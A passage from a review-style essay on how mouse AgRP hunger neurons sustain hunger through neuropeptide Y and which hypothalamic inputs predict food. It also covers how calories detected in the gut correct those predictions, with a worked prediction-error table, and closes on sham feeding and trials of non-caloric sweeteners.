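The neurons probably did not keep firing after the laser went off. In impulse recordings by Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues, 31 of 33 neurons returned to their earlier firing rate as soon as about five minutes of intermittent stimulation ended, and the other two did so within two minutes.

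Stimulating thirst neurons gave a very different result. Stimulating cells in the subfornical organ for an hour without water had no effect on how much mice drank afterwards, although the same mice drank heavily if the stimulation continued once water was available. The experiment used only four mice, but the difference was large. It means that a lasting drive is specific to the hunger circuit, and that some other mechanism must keep thirsty mice drinking.

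### Neuropeptide Y and lasting hunger

AgRP neurons release three messengers, GABA, agouti-related protein and neuropeptide Y, any of which might carry the lasting signal. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Knight's laboratory disabled each messenger in a different strain of mice, then stimulated the AgRP neurons for 15 minutes before offering food. Mice without GABA signalling from these neurons ate as much as their normal littermates. So did mice in which agouti-related protein could have no effect because the melanocortin-4 receptor was permanently blocked. Mice without neuropeptide Y did not increase their eating.

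Neuropeptide Y also acts in many other parts of the brain, so its absence might have affected eating indirectly. To test this, the researchers used a virus to restore the gene only in AgRP neurons, and the lasting effect came back. They estimated that the signal takes about 4 minutes to build up and has a decay time of about 47 minutes, long enough to last from finding food to finishing a meal.

In a further test, with food always available, the researchers alternated two minutes with the light on and two minutes with it off for two hours. Normal mice ate as much with the light off as with it on, but mice without neuropeptide Y ate while it was on and stopped within seconds of its going off. AgRP neurons can therefore drive eating in two ways, only one of which requires them to keep firing.

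It is less certain how much mice rely on the lasting signal in ordinary life. Mice that lack neuropeptide Y from conception eat and weigh about the same as other mice, so either they compensate as they develop or the remaining activity of the AgRP neurons is enough. Activating these neurons with a drug also made the mice eat more, and the researchers could not explain why drug activation worked without the peptide when moderate laser stimulation largely failed. The experiments show convincingly that neuropeptide Y can sustain hunger after the firing drops, but residual firing may also contribute.

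### Do hunger neurons punish or reward?

Hunger could drive eating because it is unpleasant and food relieves it, or because it makes food more attractive. Betley and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation. Mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with activation of AgRP neurons, and to prefer those paired with inhibition of these neurons. Mice also learned to avoid whatever accompanied activation of thirst neurons. On this reading, AgRP activity is a teaching signal that makes whatever reduces it attractive. Learned food cues reduce it within seconds, so an animal could learn to seek out the cues as well as the food.

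Mice do not work to switch off their hunger neurons, although they would be expected to if the neurons' activity were aversive. Betley's group reported this, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 2016 with a lever that interrupted constant stimulation for 20 seconds at each press. When Chen's group gave fed mice a lever that switched the stimulation on, the mice pressed it readily. They alternated between pressing and eating, and ate 1.5 grams in a session, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever did nothing.

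Mice that had learned to use the lever with food in the cage kept pressing it in sessions without food, but mice that had only ever had the lever without food pressed it no more than control mice did. Stimulation had become worth working for because it had made eating more rewarding, so the lever pressing is not evidence that the neurons' activity itself feels good.

Two further experiments support this interpretation. In the first, fed mice received an unfamiliar kind of pellet for an hour a day, and on the third day the researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons for an hour beforehand. The mice ate heavily that day and again the next, when there was no stimulation. In the second, mice tried two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, and the researchers then stimulated the neurons before the mice ate the flavour they had liked less. After four days of this, the mice preferred that flavour.

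Both findings can be true of the same neurons because the two groups measured different moments. Betley's mice disliked AgRP activity while it was happening without food, whereas Chen's mice liked food more when they got it after the activity had stopped. Similarly, a person can dislike being hungry and enjoy dinner more because of it. Chen and colleagues accept that an unpleasant signal may help to drive the search for food or to teach the animal, but they argue that the heightened reward explains the eating itself.

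The animals' refusal to press the lever for relief is still hard to reconcile with the view that the neurons' activity is unpleasant. The lasting effect of neuropeptide Y could explain it, since a 20-second pause might bring little relief if hunger takes most of an hour to fade. But then the quick drop in activity at a food cue should also bring little relief, and could hardly teach the animal much. Repeating the avoidance and lever tests in mice without neuropeptide Y, where the neurons' effects end within seconds of their firing, would help resolve the dispute.

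The pellet experiment also gives evidence about where such learning is stored. The new appetite was specific to the test pellets. It disappeared after the mice had spent a night with those pellets in their home cage, and it never developed in mice that had eaten them at home from the start, although unlimited chow at home did not prevent it. The brain had therefore recorded separate values for different foods. The laser was already off when the mice ate the pellets, so the AgRP neurons had produced a hunger that outlasted the stimulation, but a different circuit may well have linked that hunger to the pellets. That would fit Byrnes's division of the brain into steering and learning subsystems. The training made fed mice eat when they had no need to, but the researchers did not test whether it changed the body weight the mice would defend.

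## Where the prediction of food is computed

Other neurons must recognise a food pellet before AgRP neurons can respond to the sight of it. Since 2016 researchers have found several groups of cells that respond to food and connect directly to AgRP neurons. It is much less clear which cells store the memory that a particular smell, sound or place predicts food.

### An inhibitory input from the dorsomedial nucleus

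Garfield, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons*, looked for cells that could reduce AgRP activity within seconds. They put channelrhodopsin into candidate cells, cut brain slices, and flashed light on the cells' axons while recording from AgRP neurons. A current that follows the flash within a few milliseconds is good evidence of a direct synapse. Leptin-receptor cells in the lower part of the dorsomedial nucleus produced such currents. These cells inhibited all 31 AgRP neurons the group recorded, but only 4 of 45 POMC neurons.

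The group then used photometry to record from the dorsomedial cells in mice at 85 per cent of their normal weight. A 14-milligram pellet of chow raised the cells' activity before the mouse began to eat, while an inedible object of similar size did not. A 500-milligram pellet had a larger effect, as did chocolate. In mice with unlimited food, the response to chow was much weaker, but the response to chocolate was as strong as in hungry mice. The axons running to the arcuate nucleus responded to food in the same way as the cell bodies.

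Shining light on these axons cut night-time eating by about 88 per cent. Garfield and colleagues caution that the laser silenced AgRP neurons more completely than food does. When they silenced the dorsomedial cells with a drug, fed mice did not eat more during the day, so the cells are not necessary for keeping a mouse full. The dorsomedial cells' activity also faded before the mice finished eating, whereas AgRP activity stays low throughout a meal, so some other input must keep it low.

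### A relay that helps mice learn

Berrios, Li and colleagues (2021) traced the pathway back one more step in *Food cue regulation of AgRP hunger neurons guides learning*. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that release the excitatory transmitter glutamate activate the inhibitory cells in the dorsomedial nucleus, which inhibit AgRP neurons. When they interfered with this relay, food cues lowered AgRP activity less.

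The same interference made it much harder for the mice to learn a task in which a sensory cue signalled that they could obtain food. They had no such difficulty with an identical task for water, which makes it unlikely that they had trouble detecting the cue, performing the action or learning in general.

Bradford Lowell, the senior researcher, interpreted the drop in AgRP activity as a reward that draws the mouse towards the cue and the task (Medical Xpress, *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice*, 2021). Betley's group had proposed such a teaching signal in 2015, and the impaired learning is what that proposal predicts. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* offers some further support, because its training also involved an abrupt drop in AgRP activity.

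If a drop in activity helps a mouse learn what a cue predicts, some drop must occur before the mouse has learned it. Early in training, the smell or taste of the food presumably triggers the drop. The cue could then begin to trigger it as the mouse learns.

The mouse also has to remember what to do when the cue appears. Circuits that receive the teaching signal could store this memory without any change in the relay, as Byrnes's model would predict. The impaired learning is therefore evidence that the relay helps the mouse learn the task, but not that the relay stores the memory.

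### Neurons that respond to missing food

The prospect of food lowers AgRP activity. In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2026) found that the prospect of going without food raises it. They traced part of the rise to neurons in the paraventricular nucleus that express the gene *Sim2*. Activity in that nucleus as a whole restrains eating, but the Sim2 neurons excite AgRP neurons and made fed mice eat when activated.

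Walker and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that Sim2 activity fell when fasted mice received chow, with a time constant of 7.5 seconds. The fall began before the mice touched the pellet. Food cues therefore probably lower AgRP activity by simultaneously increasing inhibition from the dorsomedial nucleus and reducing excitation from the Sim2 neurons.

To study the opposite case, the group recorded from mice for 23 hours and removed their food when the lights went out, when mice normally begin to eat most. AgRP activity rose markedly within an hour. Ghrelin, insulin and leptin showed no significant change in the blood of other mice after an hour without food, so these hormones are unlikely to have caused the rise. Removing water instead of food did not raise AgRP activity.

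When the experimenters took the food away three or six hours before dark, AgRP activity still peaked early in the night, so the absence of food apparently affects it most when the mouse wants to eat.

In another experiment, mice earned all their food by poking their noses into a device that released one 20-milligram pellet for each poke. One night the device stopped delivering pellets. The mice poked rapidly at first, then gave up over several hours, and AgRP activity climbed as the poking declined. On nights when the device worked, AgRP activity dropped just before a poke. On the night without pellets, this drop was smaller, and activity rose a lot after each unrewarded poke.

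Early in the fast, the Sim2 neurons became more active only after a poke had failed to produce food. Later, their activity began to rise before the poke. Walker and colleagues suggest that by then the mice expected no pellet. The early response could simply be a reaction to a failed search, but the later one is hard to explain without some kind of learned expectation. The recordings do not show whether the Sim2 neurons formed this expectation or received it from elsewhere.

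To find out whether Sim2 neurons cause the early rise in AgRP activity, the researchers silenced them with a drug half an hour before removing the food. AgRP activity still rose, but more slowly, with a time constant 1.8 hours longer on average. The leptin-receptor cells in the dorsomedial nucleus had no detectable role in the early rise, as their activity was the same in fasting and fed mice for the first six hours. These cells respond when food arrives, whereas Sim2 neurons also respond when it is missing.

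Walker and colleagues also used tetanus toxin to stop the Sim2 neurons from releasing transmitter, and followed the mice for 12 weeks. Both sexes ate less than controls. The males gained much less weight than controls, although they used less energy. The females' weight did not differ significantly from controls.

This large effect is puzzling, because permanently silencing AgRP neurons themselves has little effect on everyday eating. Walker and colleagues still think the mice ate less because their AgRP neurons received less excitation. They point out that deleting one type of glutamate receptor from AgRP neurons also reduces food intake and body weight. But the toxin also blocked the Sim2 neurons' dense projections to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, and it blocked everything the neurons transmit, not only predictions of hunger. The researchers did not test whether the males would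 defend their lower weight, so the experiment does not show that the circuit alters what the controller defends.

### Which signals need training

The recordings from Sim2 neurons and the dorsomedial cells used chow, which laboratory mice know well. In *Leptin-activated hypothalamic BNC2 neurons acutely suppress food intake*, Tan, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared familiar foods with new ones. They had discovered a small group of inhibitory neurons in the arcuate nucleus that respond to leptin and express the gene *Bnc2*. In brain slices, these neurons inhibited 25 of 31 AgRP neurons. Activating them with light reduced eating in fasted mice, and the effect lasted at least 20 minutes after the light went off.

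In fasted mice, familiar chow activated the Bnc2 neurons within seconds, and familiar peanut butter activated them more. Chow in a container that the mice could see and smell but not open also activated them, but less strongly and for less time. In fasted mice that had never encountered peanut butter or sucrose tablets, the neurons did not respond significantly to these foods until the mice began to eat. The response to the sight and smell of these foods therefore depends on experience.

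When Tan and colleagues silenced the Bnc2 neurons in four fasted mice, chow still lowered AgRP activity, but by a smaller amount. They concluded that food cues also reach AgRP neurons by other routes. This fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar chocolate lowered AgRP activity on the first trial. If Bnc2 neurons respond only to familiar foods, some other input must have caused that drop.

A signal from the nose seems to need little or no training. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes excitatory neurons in the medial septum, a region near the front of the brain, that receive direct input from the olfactory bulb. The smell of a high-fat food activated them equally in mice that had eaten it and mice that had not. The neurons also responded to chow, whether or not the mice were hungry, but not to several other odours, including citrus-scented limonene. All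 the mice had eaten chow, so they might have recognised something common to both foods, and the response may not be inborn.

When the researchers stimulated this olfactory pathway for ten minutes before the lights went out, lean mice ate 24 per cent less over the next three hours. The same stimulation had no effect after dark, or before dark in mice made obese by a high-fat diet. The researchers mapped connections into the septum but did not trace a path from there to AgRP neurons. Food smells could therefore reduce appetite without acting through AgRP neurons.

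| Neurons | Activity when food appears | Does hunger matter? | Does the response need experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial cells with leptin receptors | Rises | Yes for chow, not for chocolate | Not tested |
| Sim2 neurons | Falls | Yes | Apparently, for the expectation of an unrewarded poke; not tested for food |
| Bnc2 neurons | Rises | Yes for chow; peanut butter also works in fed mice | Yes, for peanut butter and sucrose |
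| Septal cells that respond to smell | Rises briefly | No | Not for the high-fat food |

The learned and unlearned parts of the AgRP response may thus come from different cells. Testing the dorsomedial and Sim2 neurons with unfamiliar food would show how completely the two parts are separated.

### Predictions in the insular cortex

Tan and colleagues do not know where the learned signal originates, but the cortex is a plausible source. *Estimation of current and future physiological states in insular cortex* (2020) describes a prediction of this kind in the insular cortex, which also takes part in taste memory. Livneh and colleagues imaged neurons there while hungry or thirsty mice ate or drank until they were satisfied. The neurons' background pattern of activity changed gradually as the body recovered. A learned cue for food or water briefly shifted the pattern towards the one they would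 show once the mouse had eaten or drunk enough.

When the researchers switched on AgRP neurons in sated mice, the animals again sought food in response to the cue. The background activity in the insula, however, still matched that of a sated mouse, so it follows the state of the body rather than the artificial hunger. Livneh and colleagues proposed that the insula predicts the body's future state by combining signals about the body's present state with signals from the amygdala about food or water to come.

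The insula might send this prediction to AgRP neurons, but the pathway that Livneh's group traced in earlier work runs the other way, from AgRP neurons through the thalamus and amygdala to the insula. This pathway allows hunger to control how strongly the insula responds to food cues. The insula might instead use its prediction for something else, such as preparing the body for a meal. Silencing the insula while recording AgRP neurons during a learned cue would show whether their response to the cue depends on it.

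A prediction learned in the amygdala or cortex could reach AgRP neurons through the lateral hypothalamus. The review *Hedonics Act in Unison with the Homeostatic System* describes experiments in which rats ate in response to learned cues only if connections from the amygdala and prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus were intact, and the relay to AgRP neurons that Berrios and colleagues found begins there. However, the cues made the rats eat more, whereas activating the inhibitory end of the relay suppresses eating. The two pathways may well use different cells in the lateral hypothalamus. The lateral hypothalamus may also store some associations itself.

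### Telling a relay from a memory store

Silencing the Bnc2 neurons or blocking the relay from the lateral hypothalamus shows that a signal passes through those cells, but not whether their synapses store the memory the signal depends on.

Changing when the dorsomedial cells are silenced gives a little more information. Suppose researchers train a mouse normally and use a drug to silence these cells only during the test. If the AgRP response to a tone disappears and then returns when the drug wears off, the memory survived the silencing. But it could have been stored in the synapses of the silenced cells, since a synapse can keep its strength while the cell is not firing. If researchers instead silence the cells only during training and the mouse fails to learn, the memory may normally form in those cells, or the cells may only supply a signal needed to form it elsewhere.

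A better experiment would compare synapses after two kinds of training. One group of hungry mice hears a tone just before each pellet arrives. The other hears the same number of tones and eats the same number of pellets, but at unrelated times. The groups must be equally hungry, because fasting alone strengthens some of the inputs to AgRP neurons. The experimenters should then use photometry to check that the tone raises the activity of the dorsomedial cells and lowers that of AgRP neurons only in the paired group.

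The researchers next cut brain slices from both groups and deliver identical pulses of light to the dorsomedial axons. If the resulting currents in AgRP neurons are the same, training has probably changed something upstream, since the dorsomedial cells respond to the tone only in the paired group. The researchers can then make the same comparison at the synapses between the lateral hypothalamus and the dorsomedial cells, and after that in the amygdala or cortex.

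The amount of channelrhodopsin in the axons could distort the result. Walker and colleagues found Sim2 connections to only about 40 per cent of AgRP neurons, whereas earlier work with a broader genetic marker had found paraventricular connections to about 75 per cent. They suspected that low channelrhodopsin levels explained part of the difference. An experiment on learning would therefore need many mice, a check on channelrhodopsin levels, and a researcher who does not know which group each slice came from.

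A larger current in the paired group would show that the synapse had changed, but the change might not be a memory of the tone. If the same dorsomedial cells respond to every food cue, strengthening their synapses onto AgRP neurons would store only a single value and amplify the response to every cue. To learn that one tone predicts food and another does not, a mouse must store the difference where the two tones still activate different cells or synapses.

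The dorsomedial cells could store separate associations if some respond to one cue and some to another. The photometry recordings by Garfield and colleagues cannot show whether this happens, but imaging single dorsomedial cells while a mouse hears both tones would. Without such evidence, the direct inputs to AgRP neurons seem more likely to be a shared final route than a memory store, and the memories of individual foods and cues are probably stored further upstream. They could still be within the hypothalamus, because the lateral hypothalamus is also upstream of these inputs.

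## How calories in the gut correct the prediction

The sight of food lowers AgRP activity only briefly if the mouse never gets to eat. In *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017) put chocolate in a small cage where fasted mice could see and smell it but not reach it. After five minutes, AgRP fluorescence was 20 per cent below its starting level. After 20 minutes, with the chocolate still there, it was only 7 per cent below. When the mice were then given chocolate they could eat, fluorescence fell by 29 per cent within five minutes, and it was still 22 per cent down ten minutes after the experimenters removed the chocolate.

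Eating therefore turns a brief drop into a lasting one. The cause could be tasting and swallowing the food, or nutrients arriving in the gut.

### Food delivered straight to the stomach

Beutler and colleagues separated these possibilities by running thin tubes into the stomachs of seven mice, so the mice received food without seeing, smelling or tasting it. A pump delivered 1.2 millilitres of Ensure, a liquid meal of sugar, fat and protein, over 24 minutes. AgRP fluorescence had fallen by 15 per cent after five minutes, 20 per cent at the end of the infusion and 25 per cent ten minutes later. The same volume of water had almost no effect, so filling the stomach is not enough to cause the drop.

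The response appeared the first time each mouse received Ensure through the tube, and water still had no effect after months of testing. Beutler and colleagues call this regulation hard-wired, in contrast to the learned response to food cues. The experiment shows that the response needs no training with the tube, but it doesn't prove that the response is inborn, because the mice had been digesting food all their lives.

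The size of the fall depended on calories. Glucose, fat and protein solutions with equal calories lowered fluorescence by 27, 26 and 17 per cent. Stronger solutions had larger effects, and for glucose this held from roughly 0.3 to 2.2 kilocalories. Sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, had no effect.

Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania release, describes the same result from an independent group. Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and colleagues in J. Nicholas Betley's laboratory also infused Ensure, sugars, fats and proteins into the stomachs of mice, and found that more calories reduced AgRP activity more strongly.

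Hunger affects the response to seeing food more than the response to calories in the stomach. A pellet of chow hardly changes AgRP activity in a fed mouse, but Ensure in the stomach lowered it by 21 per cent in fed mice, about as much as in fasted ones. Calories in the stomach also weakened the response to food seen afterwards. Chow lowered fluorescence by 32 per cent in mice given water through the tube, but by only 16 per cent in those given Ensure. As in the ghrelin experiment, the starting level of activity may explain part of the difference, since Ensure had already lowered it.

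Mice with a larger drop on seeing the chow ate more of it over the next 20 minutes, and the size of the drop accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in how much they ate. When the researchers made fasted mice ill with a bacterial toxin, the drop shrank from 35 to 13 per cent and intake fell from 0.57 to 0.10 grams. Beutler and colleagues interpret the drop as a prediction of how much the animal is about to eat. But hunger could increase both the drop and the meal without the drop being a prediction. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to keep hunger constant and change only what the animal expects from the food.

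### Different routes for fat and sugar

The intestine releases hormones when it detects nutrients, and Beutler and colleagues injected several of them into fasted mice to see which would lower AgRP activity. Cholecystokinin (CCK) had its greatest effect after about 3 minutes and serotonin after about 7, and both wore off quickly. Peptide YY (PYY) took about 23 minutes, but its effect lasted longer. Together, CCK and PYY lowered activity both quickly and lastingly, and their combined effect equaled the sum of their separate effects.

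The two laboratories disagree about amylin, a hormone from the pancreas. Beutler and colleagues found that it had no immediate effect, but the Pennsylvania group reported that it lowered AgRP activity and strengthened the effects of CCK and PYY. The doses may explain the conflicting results.

An injected hormone can lower AgRP activity even if food does not normally act through that hormone, so Beutler and colleagues also blocked the hormones' receptors in four mice. Blocking the CCK-A receptor reduced the effect of fat from 36 to 12 per cent but did not change the effect of glucose. Blocking the PYY receptor changed neither. More recently, *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake in mice* found that blocking the receptor for GIP, another intestinal hormone, weakened the response to glucose and to Ensure. Blocking the receptor for GLP-1, the hormone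 that drugs such as semaglutide imitate, did not prevent the response.

Goldstein, McKnight and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothalamic detection of macronutrients via multiple gut-brain pathways*, looked for the nerves that carry these signals. They infused nutrients into either the duodenum, where the small intestine begins, or the ileum, where it ends. Fat, glucose and amino acids all lowered AgRP activity when infused into the duodenum, but only glucose did so in the ileum. The more an infusion lowered AgRP activity, the less the mice ate afterwards.

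The group then cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. Fat now had much less effect on AgRP neurons, but glucose had as much as before. Cutting the nerves that run from the gut to the spinal cord weakened the response to glucose in the duodenum and abolished the response to glucose in the ileum. This surgery also damages some fibres that run from the brain to the gut, although Goldstein and colleagues doubt that those fibres matter here. Glucose infused into the hepatic portal vein, which carries blood from the intestine to the liver, lowered AgRP activity too, so the body can detect sugar again after absorbing it.

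| Nutrient | Where infusing it lowers AgRP activity | Main route identified |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | Stomach, duodenum | CCK and the vagus nerve |
| Glucose | Stomach, duodenum, ileum, portal vein | A glucose transporter and the spinal nerves |
| Protein or amino acids | Stomach, duodenum | Unknown |
| Fructose | Stomach | PYY and the vagus nerve |

According to AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Identify a Dedicated Gut-Brain Signaling Pathway That Helps Drive Hunger* (2026), fructose inhibits AgRP neurons only modestly, while glucose inhibits them strongly by a route that does not depend on PYY. The glucose result fits the earlier finding that blocking the PYY receptor leaves the response to glucose intact. But the difference between the sugars conflicts with the rule that only calories matter, and with Beutler and colleagues' earlier finding that equal calories of fructose and glucose have similar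 effects.

Another result shows more directly that the gut does not measure calories themselves. Glucose enters the intestinal wall through a transporter called SGLT1. Goldstein and colleagues infused two altered forms of glucose that activate this transporter but that the body cannot use as fuel, and both lowered AgRP activity. Concentrated solutions of other substances also lowered it, though less and later. The gut has several chemical sensors whose combined signal usually rises with calories, but a molecule that activates one of them can produce the signal without providing energy.

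Stretching of the intestine may also reduce AgRP activity. Goldstein and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which activating the vagal neurons that detect this stretching was enough to reduce AgRP activity. Stretching isn't necessary, however, since glucose still lowered it after Goldstein's group cut the vagus, and also when the glucose was delivered through the portal vein, bypassing the intestine.

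Leptin acts far more slowly than any of these signals. Beutler and colleagues saw no change in AgRP activity in the first minutes after injecting leptin, even in mice that cannot make the hormone. Three hours later, activity in these mice had fallen by 15 per cent, compared with 3 per cent after a dummy injection. AgRP neurons therefore receive information about food in view within seconds, about food in the gut within minutes and about energy stores over hours. The gut routes can also change. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* found that these neurons responded less to fat in obese mice, but that their response to glucose and protein did not change.

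### One flavour, with and without calories

Betley's laboratory tested whether the gut only prolongs or cancels each drop in AgRP activity, or also changes how the neurons respond to the same food next time. The experiment used gels with the same flavour, one of which contained calories.

Hungry mice first received a calorie-free strawberry gel that was new to them. Seeing and smelling it did not change their AgRP activity. Eating it lowered the activity, but only for about 200 seconds. This drop became smaller over repeated trials with the gel.

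The same mice then received the gel with calories. AgRP activity fell after they ate it and stayed low. When they were given this gel a second time, activity fell before they began to eat.

Another group of mice started with the caloric gel. On the first trial, their AgRP activity did not fall until they ate, and then it stayed low. When they next received the calorie-free gel, their AgRP activity fell before they ate, as if calories were coming. About 200 seconds later, the neurons became active again.

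Betley concluded that mice can learn to associate the look or smell of a food with calories in a single trial. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain this, because repeated meals of calorie-free gel weakened the response to that gel instead of producing an early drop. The result also confirms that part of the AgRP response is learned, since the same mice responded differently to the same cue before and after a meal with calories.

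The experiment gives less complete evidence that the prediction also falls when calories fail to arrive. The drop that shrank over repeated trials came after eating, and the mice may have just got used to a new taste. A more convincing test would be to keep giving the calorie-free gel to mice that had started with the caloric one and see whether their early drop fades. The experiment also doesn't show how many foods a mouse can store separate values for, because both gels tasted of strawberry and a single stored value could account for every trial.

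The first mouthful of calorie-free gel lowered AgRP activity before the mice could have learned anything about it. As with the unfamiliar chocolate, the cause could be either an inborn response to the taste or past experience with similar foods. Either would give an animal a starting estimate for an unfamiliar food, which the gut could then correct.

### A worked example of correction by error

Psychologists often describe this kind of correction with a simple rule. The animal compares what it expected with what it got, and moves its expectation part of the way towards the result:

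new prediction = old prediction + fraction × (calories detected − old prediction)

Suppose a flavour leads a mouse to expect 10 kilocalories, the gut detects none, and the fraction is 0.3. These numbers only illustrate the rule, as nobody has measured such a fraction for AgRP neurons.

| Meal | Predicted (kcal) | Detected (kcal) | Error (kcal) | New prediction (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | −10.0 | 7.0 |
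| 2 | 7.0 | 0 | −7.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0 | −4.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0 | −3.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | 1.7 |

The prediction falls quickly at first, when the error is large, then more slowly, and never quite reaches zero. The same rule can also raise a prediction. A mouse that expects nothing from a new flavour and receives 10 kilocalories would expect 3 the next time. If the fraction were 0.02 instead of 0.3, it would expect only 0.2, and the early drop in AgRP activity might be too small to see. An early drop does appear after a single meal of caloric gel, which suggests that the fraction is fairly large, if the brain uses anything like this rule.

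The rule is at best incomplete, because it overwrites the old prediction, whereas extinction seems to leave the old association in place. A photometry signal can show whether one cue lowers activity more than another, but not how many kilocalories a mouse expects.

AgRP neurons could plausibly signal the error in the prediction, because food cues and gut signals both reach them. With the calorie-free gel, their activity rose again after 200 seconds, roughly as expected if they were signaling missing calories. But the rise could equally be ordinary hunger returning after the effect of the cue had worn off.

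*Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling in the striatum* provides some evidence that these neurons help correct the prediction. The researchers deleted the gene *Crat* in mice to make AgRP neurons worse at sensing the body's metabolic state, then gave the mice a new food, peanut butter chips. On the first exposure, AgRP activity fell as much in the altered mice as in normal mice. Over repeated exposures, the fall grew in normal mice but not in the altered mice, whether they were fed or fasted.

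The researchers concluded that the altered mice could not take the calories in the peanut butter into account. AgRP neurons therefore do more than reflect a prediction formed elsewhere, though they may only supply a teaching signal and not store the memory.

The timing of the drop in AgRP activity also seems to matter. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, the conditioned feeding response did not develop if the laser kept the neurons active throughout the training session. The researchers suggest that an abrupt fall in activity, together with calories in the gut, links the cues the animal is sensing to the food, and so changes how those cues affect later meals.

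### Sugar through a tube, and the blood that follows

In *AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose*, Glat, Bowen and colleagues (2026) recorded the learned and gut-driven parts of the response in one session. They put glucose sensors into the carotid arteries of mice and measured AgRP neuron activity by photometry. After a five-hour fast, each mouse received water or one of four doses of glucose through a tube passed down its throat. Over several days, every mouse received all five treatments in random order.

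AgRP activity reached its lowest point about 2.4 minutes after delivery, slightly before blood glucose began to rise. This low point was the same at every dose, which makes sense if it reflects an expectation, since the mice could not know how much glucose was coming. Mice receiving their first dose showed no early fall, but mice that had received glucose in earlier sessions showed one even when given water.

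Glat and colleagues calculate that the fall began on average four minutes before delivery. This estimate is imprecise because they used 20-minute windows to identify the onset. A window centred four minutes before delivery also includes the first six minutes after it, and activity from those minutes can make the response seem to start earlier than it did. The difference between the first session and later ones is better evidence of learning, but no group received only water, so the mice may have been responding to repeated handling rather than to an association between handling and glucose.

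To isolate the slower part of the response, the group subtracted a template of the early fall. The remaining inhibition was much larger at high doses. It followed the rate of change in blood glucose, with a lag of about five minutes, more closely than it followed the glucose level. Because the rate of change can indicate where glucose is heading, even this slower signal may help the brain anticipate glucose levels. But the correlations were modest, accounting for about a quarter of the variation, and each dose was tested in no more than six mice.

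The function of the early fall in AgRP activity is also unclear. Glat and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that a stronger fall predicts better glucose tolerance, meaning that the body clears sugar more effectively. A stronger early response went with a faster drop in blood glucose but also a faster rise, and a related measure of activity before delivery predicted a larger overall rise. The researchers also did not manipulate the neurons, so differences in hunger could have affected both AgRP activity and the handling of sugar.

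### Eating without absorbing

Long before photometry, physiologists used sham feeding to separate the taste of food from its calories. The animal chews and swallows normally, but the food drains out through an opening in its stomach before the intestine can absorb it. Rats eat much more this way than in an ordinary meal.

Davis and Campbell reported in 1973 that rats eat more over repeated sessions of sham feeding. If only nutrients in the gut stopped a meal, a rat should eat as much in its first sham meal as in its tenth. In 1989 Weingarten and Kulikovsky examined whether learning causes the increase.

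In David Booth's work on conditioned satiety, rats ate two flavours, one paired with concentrated carbohydrate and the other with dilute carbohydrate. When he later offered both at the same strength, the rats ate less of the flavour that had come with more calories. They had learned how filling each flavour would be, and stopped eating before their guts could have detected a difference.

A rat shows this learned restraint at its first sham meal because the food has always been filling before. Over repeated sham meals, the flavour is no longer followed by its usual consequences, and the restraint extinguishes. In the worked example, a rat that initially expected 10 kilocalories would expect 1.7 after five such meals, and so would have much less reason to stop eating.

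If conditioned satiety is responsible for the change in intake, a rat should show little early restraint with a flavour it has never digested, and a few normal meals with the drain closed should bring the restraint back for the flavour eaten in those meals. If intake rose only because the rats were getting used to the apparatus or growing hungrier because they were losing food, it should rise for every flavour at once.

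Beutler's recordings don't show that the learned drop in AgRP activity ends a meal early, as conditioned satiety does. Booth's rats ate less of the flavour they associated with more calories, whereas Beutler's mice ate more after a larger drop. These results don't contradict each other, because the mice differed in how full or ill they were, not in what they had learned about the chow. The same kind of training can also make animals prefer the richer flavour, so learning that a food is filling does not mean learning to avoid it.

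Taste may restrain eating even without learning. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* points out that AgRP activity drops so much before the first bite that little was known about how it changes from moment to moment during eating. The activity fell briefly when mice first ate calorie-free gel, which suggests that something in the mouth affects these neurons, and sham feeding would preserve that signal.

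### Sweeteners, hunger and body weight

A diet drink is a mild version of the same experiment because it tastes sweet but has almost no calories. Hungry animals still want it. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* found that activating AgRP neurons made well-fed mice drink saccharin solution, and that these neurons are part of the reason food-restricted mice drink more of it.

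Chakravartti and colleagues tested the immediate effects of sucralose in people in a 2025 *Nature Metabolism* trial. On separate days, 75 young adults drank water sweetened with sucralose, water sweetened with sugar, and plain water. The researchers measured blood flow in the hypothalamus with magnetic resonance imaging. Participants had higher hypothalamic blood flow and felt hungrier after sucralose than after sugar. Sugar raised blood glucose, and larger rises were associated with larger reductions in hypothalamic blood flow.

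The result fits a circuit that becomes less active only when calories arrive, but this kind of brain imaging cannot separate AgRP neurons from their neighbours. Compared with water, sucralose raised hypothalamic blood flow but did not make people hungrier, so the difference in hunger between the two sweet drinks seems to come mostly from sugar reducing hunger rather than sucralose increasing it.

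The longer trials don't support the idea that sweeteners cause weight gain. De Ruyter, Olthof and colleagues (2012) gave 641 Dutch children a daily drink for 18 months, sweetened either with sugar or with sucralose and another sweetener. The drinks tasted much alike, and the children did not know which they had. Those given the sugar-free drink gained 6.4 kilograms on average, compared with 7.4 kilograms in the sugar group. In a trial by Peters, Beck and colleagues (2016), adults in a weight-loss programme who drank diet drinks lost more weight over a year than those who drank only water, though the American Beverage Association paid for that study.

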